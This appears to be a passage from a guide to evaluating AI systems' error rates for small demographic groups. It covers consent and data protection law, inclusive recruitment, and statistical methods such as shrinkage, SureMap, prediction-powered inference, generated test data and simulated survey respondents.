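The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 is the strictest of these. Before collecting someone's fingerprint, voiceprint or scan of face geometry, a company must explain the purpose in writing and get the person's written permission. People can sue for $1,000 if the company was negligent, or $5,000 if it broke the law intentionally or recklessly. A photograph is not a biometric identifier under the Act, but courts have allowed claims over face measurements that software took from photographs.

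Reusing a dataset does not remove this risk. In 2020, two Illinois residents sued Microsoft and Amazon for downloading Diversity in Faces, a set of photographs that IBM had released to help make face recognition fairer. Both companies won in 2022, because the court found that too little of what they had done took place in Illinois.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits the use of certain sensitive data unless an exception applies. The sensitive data include data about ethnic origin, health, religion and sexual orientation, and biometric data used to identify people. Age and gender are not on the list, although they are still personal data. Skin tone is not listed either, but it can reveal ethnic origin, so it is safest to treat it as sensitive.

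Explicit consent is one exception, but the person must be free to refuse and able to withdraw consent later. Data protection authorities doubt that employees can freely refuse their employer's request, which is another reason not to rely on colleagues' data.

The EU's AI Act provides a second route, which does not depend on consent. Article 10(5) of the original Act let providers of high-risk systems, such as hiring software, use sensitive data to find and correct bias, but only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. Providers also had to secure the data, restrict and document access, keep it from other parties, and delete it once they had corrected the bias or reached the end of the storage period.

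In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added Article 4a, which extends this permission beyond providers of high-risk AI systems to organisations that use those systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems. The article, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, still requires the processing to be "strictly necessary" and subject to appropriate safeguards. European data protection authorities had asked for such limits in January, according to the National Law Review.

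The amended Act leaves the GDPR in force except where Article 4a changes it, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. An evaluator still has to tell people how their data will be used, keep it secure and collect no more than the evaluation needs.

A bank that wants to test its own credit model can consider Article 4a and should plan to meet the detailed conditions of the original Article 10(5). Those conditions would rule out publishing the data, so anyone building a shared benchmark like FHIBE needs consent.

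The rules may change again. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that EU member states agreed in October 2026 on a negotiating position for a separate law that would loosen data protection and make it easier to train AI on personal data. Until such a law is in force, evaluators should follow the existing rules.

### The burden on small groups

Even with consent, direct collection places the greatest burden on people in small groups. In the earlier example with 1,000 people from each group, minority users were 19 times as likely as others to have to take part. Barocas and colleagues report an objection by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and others that requiring already disadvantaged people to supply data is itself a form of injustice.

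Recruiting more people from the majority is no substitute for recruiting members of the group being tested. Not testing can also harm the group, because its members may then discover the system's faults by using it. This is a good reason to ask people to take part, but it doesn't justify pressing them to.

Pay compensates people for their time, but it cannot undo the harm if someone misuses their image. The right to withdraw has a similar limit, as FHIBE's consent form stated.

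Sharing a dataset can also reduce the number of people who need to take part. If ten companies each recruit 300 people from the same small group, they need 3,000 participants in total, whereas a shared dataset might need only 300. However, a public dataset exposes its participants to more risk, and developers may train on it despite the terms of use. A trusted organisation could reduce both risks by keeping the data private and running the tests for companies. Generated images may further reduce the need for participants, but they have limits, which the next section discusses.

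None of this helps if members of the group do not want the system to work better on them. Barocas and colleagues note that people may see face recognition as a threat whether it works well or badly. The evaluator should therefore consult members of the group before deciding to collect data, and be prepared to drop the project.

### Recruitment that shuts people out

Some people want to contribute data but can't. Barocas and colleagues cite research in which many disabled people could not record and upload the video or speech samples that could have improved AI systems for people with similar disabilities.

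An evaluation can miss the most important errors when some people are unable to contribute data. Suppose 200 people with a speech impairment try to contribute recordings to a test of a speech recogniser, but only 80 manage to upload them. If the recogniser gets 10% of words wrong for those 80 and would get 30% wrong for the other 120, the average error rate for all 200 would be 22%, but the evaluator will measure 10%.

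Rules meant to protect participants can have the same effect. The FHIBE project excluded adults whose disability or illness could seriously impair their ability to protect themselves from abuse. Its limits on helping people sign up may also have kept out some who needed assistance. The project asked participants about disability, but Sony AI publishes only the totals, so an evaluator cannot use the dataset to compare disabled people with others.

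Before recruiting, an evaluator should test the whole process, from the consent form to the upload, with disabled people. Participants should be able to choose how they contribute, such as through a phone call, a home visit or a session with a helper they choose. Since the method can affect the quality of a recording, the evaluator should offer every method to every group and record which one each person used. Counting how many people from each group begin, finish and drop out at each step will show where the process fails, and a short call to those who dropped out may reveal why.

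## When a group remains too small

Some groups will still have too few people after planning and recruitment. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, give an example from US hospital records of people with diabetes. Their test set of 5,000 patients included 2,689 women. Of these women, 620 were over 80, and only six of those were Hispanic. Dividing the patients by race or ethnicity, age and gender produced 32 groups, and nearly half had fewer than 25 patients. Even if a system made no errors on the six Hispanic women over 80, Wilson's 95% interval for their error rate would extend to 39%.

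The evaluator then has six options, each with its own assumption:

| Option | What the evaluator has to assume |
|---|---|
| Recruit more members of the group | The new recruits resemble the members who will use the system |
| Merge the group with others | The merged groups have similar error rates |
| Report a wide interval | Nothing new |
| Borrow information from other groups | The group's error rate is related to the others' in the way a statistical model describes |
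| Use model predictions on unlabelled cases | The labelled cases are a random sample of the group's cases |
| Generate or alter examples | The system treats artificial examples as it treats real ones |

### Recruiting, merging or accepting a wide interval

Recruiting more people is the best option because it adds information about the group itself, but enlarging a random sample is a slow way to reach them. Herlihy and colleagues would have needed about 166,000 patients to find 199 Hispanic women over 80, enough to tell an error rate of 10% from one of 20%. An evaluator would have to look for these women directly, for example through clinics that serve many of them, and assume that patients at those clinics are like the rest of the group.

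The usual shortcut is to merge groups, for example by combining several small ethnic groups into "other", or by dropping a factor and reporting on all women over 80. The interval becomes narrower, but it describes a different set of people. Suppose a system makes six errors on 20 people in group A, four on 50 in group B and five on 50 in group C. The merged error rate is 12.5%, with a 95% interval from 7.7% to 19.6%, which hides the 30% error rate in group A. The merged rate also depends on how many people come from each group. With 100 people from A and the same error rates, it would be 19.5%.

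Evaluators can reasonably merge groups when they have a specific reason to expect similar error rates, as they may for neighbouring age bands or skin tones. An "Other" category rarely meets this standard. The lack of a significant difference between small groups is not a good reason to merge them. Evaluators should decide which groups to merge before seeing the error rates, and publish the size and error count of each original group so that readers can separate them again.

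A wide interval can still be useful. For the six errors among 20 people in group A, Wilson's interval runs from 14.5% to 51.9%. That is very imprecise, but enough to conclude that the system's error rate for group A is probably above a 10% benchmark. The evaluator should publish this interval even when using one of the remaining three options, because it shows what can be concluded from the group's own data alone.

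### Shrinkage

Government statisticians have a similar problem when a national survey includes only a few households from each county. They combine each county's own figure with information from other counties, which they call borrowing strength. Datta and Ghosh (2012), in *Small Area Shrinkage Estimation*, trace the method to a 1956 result by Charles Stein, who proved that when someone estimates three or more averages at once, pulling them towards a common value reduces the total squared error. In 1979 Fay and Herriot extended the approach to areas with unequal amounts of data, to estimate incomes in small places. The same method works for groups defined by age, sex and other characteristics.

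In its simplest form, the estimate is a weighted average:

estimate = γ × group's observed rate + (1 − γ) × overall rate

γ = σ² / (σ² + d)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true error rates across groups, and d is the squared standard error of the group's observed rate. If the group is large, d is small, γ is close to 1 and the estimate stays near the observed rate. If the group is small, the estimate moves towards the overall rate, an effect called shrinkage.

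Suppose a group has an observed error rate of 30%, the overall rate is 10%, and σ is 5 percentage points. For d, the evaluator can use 0.1 × 0.9 / n, or 0.09/n:

| People in the group | Standard error | γ | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.7 points | 0.36 | 17% |
| 100 | 3.0 points | 0.74 | 25% |
| 500 | 1.3 points | 0.93 | 29% |

The formula for d uses the overall rate of 10% because, for a group with no errors, the group's own rate would give d = 0 and γ = 1, so shrinkage would have no effect.

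Shrinkage reduces the effect of chance on the error rates estimated for small groups. If the system's true error rate for a group of 20 is 10%, it will make six or more errors about 1% of the time, so an evaluator who looks at 100 such groups should expect about one such result. Across many groups of 20 whose true rates vary around 10% with a standard deviation of 5 points, the observed rates are typically off by about 6.7 points and the shrunk estimates by about 4.0.

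Shrinkage improves estimates on average across groups, but it makes them worse for the groups the evaluation is meant to find. If the system fails on 30% of a group, samples of 20 will give shrunk estimates that average 17%, and only 23% of samples will give an estimate above 20%. Even when the observed rate is 30%, the model's 95% interval runs from about 9% to 25%, which excludes the true rate. This happens because a rate of 30% is four standard deviations above the overall rate, so the model gives such a group almost no probability. The evaluator cannot tell from 20 people whether a high observed rate is due to chance or a real failure.

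The result also depends heavily on σ. With σ at 2 points, the estimate for the group of 20 would be 12%, and with σ at 10 points it would be 24%. The evaluator has to estimate σ from the variation in the observed rates, after subtracting the part due to sampling error. A handful of groups gives only a rough value, so it helps to recalculate the estimate with several plausible values of σ.

### Regression models for intersectional groups

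Hispanic women over 80 probably have more in common with other Hispanic women and other people over 80 than with the average patient. In *Model-based metrics*, Miller, Gatys and colleagues (2021) use these similarities to estimate performance for small groups. Their method applies to systems that give each person a score, such as a risk of disease. They fit a model of how the scores depend on the true outcome, the person's age, sex and race, and other information such as blood pressure. They then simulate many scores for each group and calculate the performance measure from them.

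Miller and colleagues tested the method on samples of up to 10,000 people from a simulated population of five million, for which they knew the true performance in every group. In all six versions of the test, at least one of their models was more accurate than the raw group results, and the gains were largest for the smallest groups. But a model that was too simple could be less accurate than the raw results. When race and age affected the scores jointly, a model that allowed only separate effects had much larger errors.

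To catch such failures, Miller and colleagues recommend checking how well the model predicts the scores of people left out of the fitting, and going back to the raw results for any group where a simple curve fitted to that group alone does better. The check is sensible but will be weak for a group with only a few people to leave out. Their confidence intervals were also slightly too narrow, and they acknowledge that "there is no substitute for better data".

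Herlihy and colleagues model the performance measure directly, so their method also works for systems without scores, such as speech recognisers. In their model, each group's error rate is the sum of an overall rate, an effect for each of its characteristics, an effect for the exact intersection, and effects of other factors such as earlier hospital visits. A penalty called the lasso sets an effect to zero unless the data support it well enough. Without a penalty, the model would give the raw rates, and a very large penalty would give every group the same rate. They choose a penalty in between by cross-validation, which tests each setting on data left out of the fitting.

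In tests on the diabetes records, this method and two simpler kinds of shrinkage were much more accurate than the raw rates for groups of 25 or fewer, and all three performed about equally well overall. The gain in certainty was smaller. The method's 95% intervals contained the true value about as often as they should, but were at most about 20% narrower than the standard ones. Narrowing the standard intervals by 20% would take about 56% more people, so six patients would give roughly the precision of nine. The intervals from Miller and colleagues' method were narrower still, but missed the true value too often.

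Herlihy and colleagues also found no significant variation in the false negative rate between groups, but judged the sample too small to settle the question.

### SureMap

Khodak, Mackey and colleagues (2024), in *SureMap*, build on both methods and add a new source of information: results from other organisations that use the same AI system. For groups defined by sex and age, SureMap works as follows:

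1. Calculate each group's average error and count its members. Estimate one variance for individual errors, shared by all groups, and divide it by each group's size to get d.
2. Describe how the true error rates may differ, as the sum of a starting value, a shift shared by everyone, an effect of sex, an effect of age, and an effect specific to the intersection. The model assumes that each kind of effect follows a bell curve around zero with its own standard deviation.
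3. Choose those standard deviations by minimising an estimate of the total error.
4. Combine each group's average with what the model predicts from the other groups, giving more weight to the average when the group is large.
5. If results from other organisations are available, use them to set the starting values.

The second step determines which effects a small group's estimate can borrow from other groups' data. With race as a third factor, there would be eight kinds of effect: one shared by everyone, three for single factors, three for pairs and one for the full intersection. Only a group's own data can reveal the effect specific to its intersection. In Buolamwini and Gebru's test of Microsoft's gender classifier, the error rates were 6.0% for darker-skinned men, 1.7% for lighter-skinned women and 0.0% for lighter-skinned men. Adding the separate effects of skin type and gender predicts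 7.7% for darker-skinned women, but the actual rate was 20.8%. An evaluator with data on very few darker-skinned women would have estimated a rate close to 7.7%.

The third step uses Stein's unbiased risk estimate, the "SURE" in the name, which estimates how far the shrunk rates are from the true ones without knowing the true ones. For one group and a fixed target, it is:

estimated squared error = (shrunk rate − observed rate)² + 2γd − d

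The first term grows as the estimate moves away from the data, and the second grows as the estimate follows the noise in the data more closely. A single group's figure is unreliable and can be negative, so the method adds up the figures for all the groups, giving larger groups more weight.

A simplified version with a single γ shows how this can go wrong. Suppose ten groups have 20 people each, and the target is 10%. One group has six errors, three have one, three have two, and three have three. In squared percentage points, d is 45, and the total estimated error is 450 with no shrinkage and 100 with complete shrinkage. It is lowest, at 82, when γ is 0.18. The group with an observed error rate of 30% then gets an estimate of 13.6%, because γ is chosen to minimize the total across all ten groups and the other nine are close to the target.

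Khodak and colleagues tested SureMap by drawing small samples from large datasets and comparing its estimates with the results from the full datasets. With one organisation's data, SureMap was significantly more accurate than its competitors in two tests. One used about 100,000 diabetes records to evaluate a model that predicted whether patients were discharged after a hospital stay, and the other used census data to evaluate a language model that predicted people's income. Most of the gain was in small groups. On Common Voice, a public collection of speech recordings, SureMap was only about as good as an older shrinkage method, and when data were extremely scarce, giving every group the overall average worked best. SureMap also lost its advantage when a few very large errors dominated the results, as happens when errors are squared.

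Results from other organisations helped more. In one test, 50 US states and territories each evaluated the same income model, trained on data from California. With a tenth of the data, SureMap typically halved the error of the raw group averages, although it did worse than them in two of the 50. Even one other organisation's results improved the estimates. Organisations have to share only each group's average and count, plus an estimate of the variance, which is easier to agree to than sharing people's records.

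Khodak and colleagues left groups with fewer than 40 records in the full data out of these tests because they had no reliable true value for them. They warn that SureMap is biased towards finding less disparity, which could make a system look fairer than it is, and advise users to look at confidence intervals as well. An evaluator should never conclude from a shrunk estimate alone that a system works for a small group. Shrinkage is more useful for deciding which of many small groups to investigate first, as long as the evaluator also looks at groups with high raw rates.

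### Predictions on unlabelled cases

Sometimes a group has plenty of cases but few labels. A company may have thousands of chatbot conversations with members of a group, but only enough money for experts to check 100 of them. A second AI model can grade all the conversations cheaply, but its grades may be wrong. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced, uses the expert labels to correct the predictions:

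estimate = average prediction for all cases + average of (label − prediction) for labelled cases

Suppose the second model marks 12% of the answers in 2,000 conversations as wrong. Experts check a random 100 and find 15 wrong answers, while the model marked 10 of the same 100 as wrong. The model's rate is five points too low in the checked sample, so the corrected estimate is 12% + 5%, or 17%.

The estimate is more precise than the experts' 15% if the model is accurate enough. Suppose the model caught eight of the 15 wrong answers and marked two correct ones as wrong, so that it disagreed with the experts on nine answers. The standard error falls from 3.6 points with the labels alone to 3.0 points, about what 146 labels would give without the model. If the model had disagreed with the experts on 20 answers, the standard error would have been about 4.5 points, and the evaluator would have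 done better to ignore the predictions.

*PPI++* (2023) solves this problem by adjusting how much the predictions count:

estimate = average label + λ × (average prediction for all cases − average prediction for labelled cases)

With λ = 1 this is the original method, and with λ = 0 the predictions have no effect. The best λ is the covariance of the labels and predictions divided by the variance of the predictions. In the example, λ is 0.72, the estimate is 16.4% and the standard error is 2.8 points. If ρ is the correlation between labels and predictions, using the best λ multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ². Here ρ is 0.61, so the 100 labels give about the same precision as 158 labels would without predictions.

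The guarantee in *PPI++* that its intervals always improve on those from labels alone holds only for large samples, as Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) show in *No Free Lunch*. The evaluator has to estimate λ from the same few labels, which adds error. For data that follow a bell curve, the method helps only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of labels. That threshold is 0.24 for 20 labels and 0.10 for 100. The usual intervals also tend to be too narrow, because the evaluator chooses λ to fit the labelled sample.

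Unlike shrinkage, prediction-powered inference does not require groups to resemble each other. It does require that the labelled cases be selected at random within the group, and that there be a large pool of unlabelled cases whose group is known. It therefore does little for an evaluator who has only 20 members of a group and has already labelled all of them.

Data from other groups can still improve the predictions. In *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026) learn from other tasks how an AI grader's scores relate to human scores, then correct the remaining error with labels from the task of interest. Each group can be treated as a task. The confidence intervals become narrower if the grader's mistakes are similar across groups. If they are not, the group's own labels still correct the bias. Shifting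 or rescaling the scores gains nothing over *PPI++*, so the method helps only if the relationship between the grader's scores and human scores is curved, for example if the grader's scores bunch near the top of the scale.

Emmenegger and colleagues used their method to test whether language models answer election questions differently when a prompt mentions the user's race or party. They made 72 comparisons between versions of a prompt and had people rate 40 pairs of answers in each, which took 14,400 ratings from 5,760 participants. Their method gave narrower intervals than prediction-powered inference applied to each comparison alone. In a separate test with known answers, the intervals missed the true value too often when λ was tuned on very small samples. Fixing λ at 1 made the intervals more reliable, so it is the safer choice with 40 labels or fewer if the predictions are good.

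### Combining predictions with shrinkage

Kawano and colleagues combine the two approaches. They first calculate a tuned prediction-powered estimate for each group, then use the Fay–Herriot weight to shrink it toward a rate predicted from the group's average prediction, rather than toward the overall rate.

Suppose an AI grader, run on thousands of unlabelled cases, predicts an error rate of 25% for the group of 20 whose observed rate was 30%. With the same γ of 0.36, shrinking toward this target gives an estimate of about 27% instead of 17%. A good prediction can stop shrinkage from hiding a failure. But if the grader misses the system's errors, for example because both handle the group's dialect poorly, the target will be too low and the failure will stay hidden.

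Kawano and colleagues tested the method on 9,324 benchmark questions of 34 types, which they used to estimate the accuracy of Microsoft's phi-4 language model. They labelled a random tenth of the questions, or about 27 of each type, and repeated this 100 times. One predictor was strong: the share of earlier models that had answered the question correctly. Another was weak: whether one particular mathematics model had answered it correctly. The table gives the typical error in percentage points:

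| Method | Strong predictor | Weak predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 7.4 | 10.6 |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | 7.4 | 8.0 |
| Labels, shrunk towards predicted rates | 6.7 | 7.8 |
| Tuned estimates, shrunk towards predicted rates | 6.1 | 7.5 |
| The same, also borrowing within each benchmark | 5.9 | 7.2 |

The last method also used the grouping of question types into five benchmarks, so the estimate for each type drew more on other types from the same benchmark. Reducing the error from 8.2 to 5.9 points by labelling alone would take nearly twice as many labels. The 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 93% to 95% of the time, depending on the method. Shrinking the estimates towards a plain overall average barely improved on using labels alone, so most of the gain came from the predictions and from knowing which types were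 related.

The second test used the PRISM ratings of chatbot responses, divided into 63 combinations of chatbot and conversation type. When the method used both an AI grader and facts such as response length, the typical error with a tenth of the ratings fell from 2.5 points to 1.5 on the 100-point scale. In the quarter of combinations with the least precise results, the average interval width fell from 15 points to 7.

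An evaluator with real data does not know the true values, so they need another way to choose between methods. Kawano and colleagues divide the labelled sample into five parts, fit each method to four of them and compare its estimates with the fifth. The fifth part also has sampling error, which makes every method look worse than it is, so they subtract an estimate of that error. In the PRISM test, the estimated error of the chosen method averaged 1.07 times its true value with this correction and 4 times without it.

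This is the most promising of the methods for a company with many records, a good grader and a random labelled sample. But the groups in both tests were types of question or conversation, not groups of people, and the coverage figures are averages over all of them. Even with an average of 94%, the intervals for a few unusual groups could be wrong much more often.

### Altered examples

An evaluator can also make new test data, either by changing real examples or by generating synthetic ones. Changing one feature at a time is a good way to look for causes. Suppose an evaluator takes 500 photographs and makes a lighter-skinned and a darker-skinned version of each. A face detector misses both versions of 20 photographs, only the darker version of 30, and only the lighter version of ten. The error rates are 10% for the darker versions and 6% for the lighter ones. Because each pair shares a pose,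 background and light, the standard error of the gap is 1.25 points, compared with about 1.7 for two separate sets of 500 people.

This four-point gap is the effect of changing the image. The gap between real groups could be larger or smaller, because people with different skin tones also differ in other ways, including their hairstyles, the cameras they use and where they take photographs. Swapping names or dialects in text, as in the studies of ChatGPT and of African American English described earlier, has the same limitation.

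The change may also affect more than the evaluator intended. An image model asked to darken someone's skin may alter the nose or the background as well. Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues (2026), in *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research*, describe a similar problem with text. When researchers alter one part of a prompt, a language model may infer a different kind of person, so the two versions differ in more than the intended detail. Reviewers should compare a sample of the pairs without knowing which change the evaluator wanted. It also helps to run each unaltered example twice, since many language models give different answers to identical prompts, and a difference within a pair counts as an effect only if it is larger than that variation.

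### Generated faces

Fully generated faces allow more control still, and for some systems they are the natural test data. *Bias Analysis for Synthetic Face Detection* (2025) tests software that distinguishes generated faces from real ones, by comparing generated faces with and without particular features. Generated faces with blond hair were more likely to be classified as real. Because the software is meant to detect generated faces, this result does not need to apply to photographs of people, though it may not hold for other image generators.

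For most systems the evaluator does need to make that extension, and the evidence is discouraging. *Beyond Real Faces* (2025) reviews face recognition models trained on generated faces. On a benchmark of real faces from four ethnic groups, most of these models did worse for every group than models trained on real photographs. They also typically made the most errors on African faces, while models trained on real photographs made the most on Asian faces. This evidence concerns training rather than testing, but it suggests that generated faces do not represent all groups equally well. Generated faces may also inherit biases from the real photographs used to produce them, many of which developers collected from the web without consent.

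A face generator cannot supply more information about a group than its makers had. If it learned what a group looks like from 20 people, 10,000 generated faces will mostly be variations on those 20. A confidence interval calculated from the 10,000 faces will be very narrow, but it will describe the generator's output rather than the group.

Before relying on generated faces, an evaluator can test the system on real and generated faces from a large group. If the error rate is 10% on the real faces and 4% on the generated ones, the generated faces are too easy. Similar rates would be encouraging, but the rates could still differ for a small group that appeared less often in the generator's training data.

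### Simulated respondents

Some companies now sell access to simulated survey respondents, which are language models instructed to answer as a person of a certain age, sex or background. An evaluator might consider using them to estimate how satisfied a small group is with a product. Kutzner and colleagues review the evidence and find that simulated answers often match the average of a whole population but tend to vary too little, so they understate the differences of opinion within a group. Effects in simulated experiments correlate strongly with those in real people but are systematically too large. Models trained to be helpful are also bad at imitating people who do not understand a product, who may be the users a system serves worst.

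Simulated answers that match a whole population's may not match those of the groups within it. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) cites a study in which the correlation between GPT-4o's simulated answers and human answers was about 90% of the highest the researchers thought attainable. But the simulated differences by gender, region and ethnicity did not consistently match those among real people, and the researchers cautioned against using the simulation to study groups.

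A small human sample can correct much of the error in population figures estimated from simulated answers. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) compares several ways of simulating answers to health and opinion surveys. Kutzner and colleagues report in their 2026 review that simulation alone left a bias of 24% to 86%, and that correction with a small human sample reduced this to below 5%. They conclude that scarce human answers are better used to correct the estimates than to train the model.

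However, a correction for the whole population can increase the error for one group. Suppose simulated satisfaction is 6 points too low for group A, which makes up 80% of users, and 1 point too high for group B. The average error is −4.6 points. Adding 4.6 points to everyone's score leaves group A 1.4 points too low but puts group B 5.6 points too high. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* reports a case in which correcting for the whole population reduced the bias for non-Hispanic white people by 44.7% and increased it for women by 58.5%.

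The correction therefore has to use answers from the group itself, and there are still too few of them. Kutzner and colleagues point out that 30 human respondents from a group cannot support a strong claim that a simulation is right or wrong about that group. If about half of the 30 say they are satisfied, the 95% margin of error is 18 percentage points either way, so a simulation could be wrong by 15 points without the evaluator noticing. Simulated respondents can help to find confusing questions before a survey starts, but they are not evidence of how well a system works for a group that evaluators have been unable to survey.
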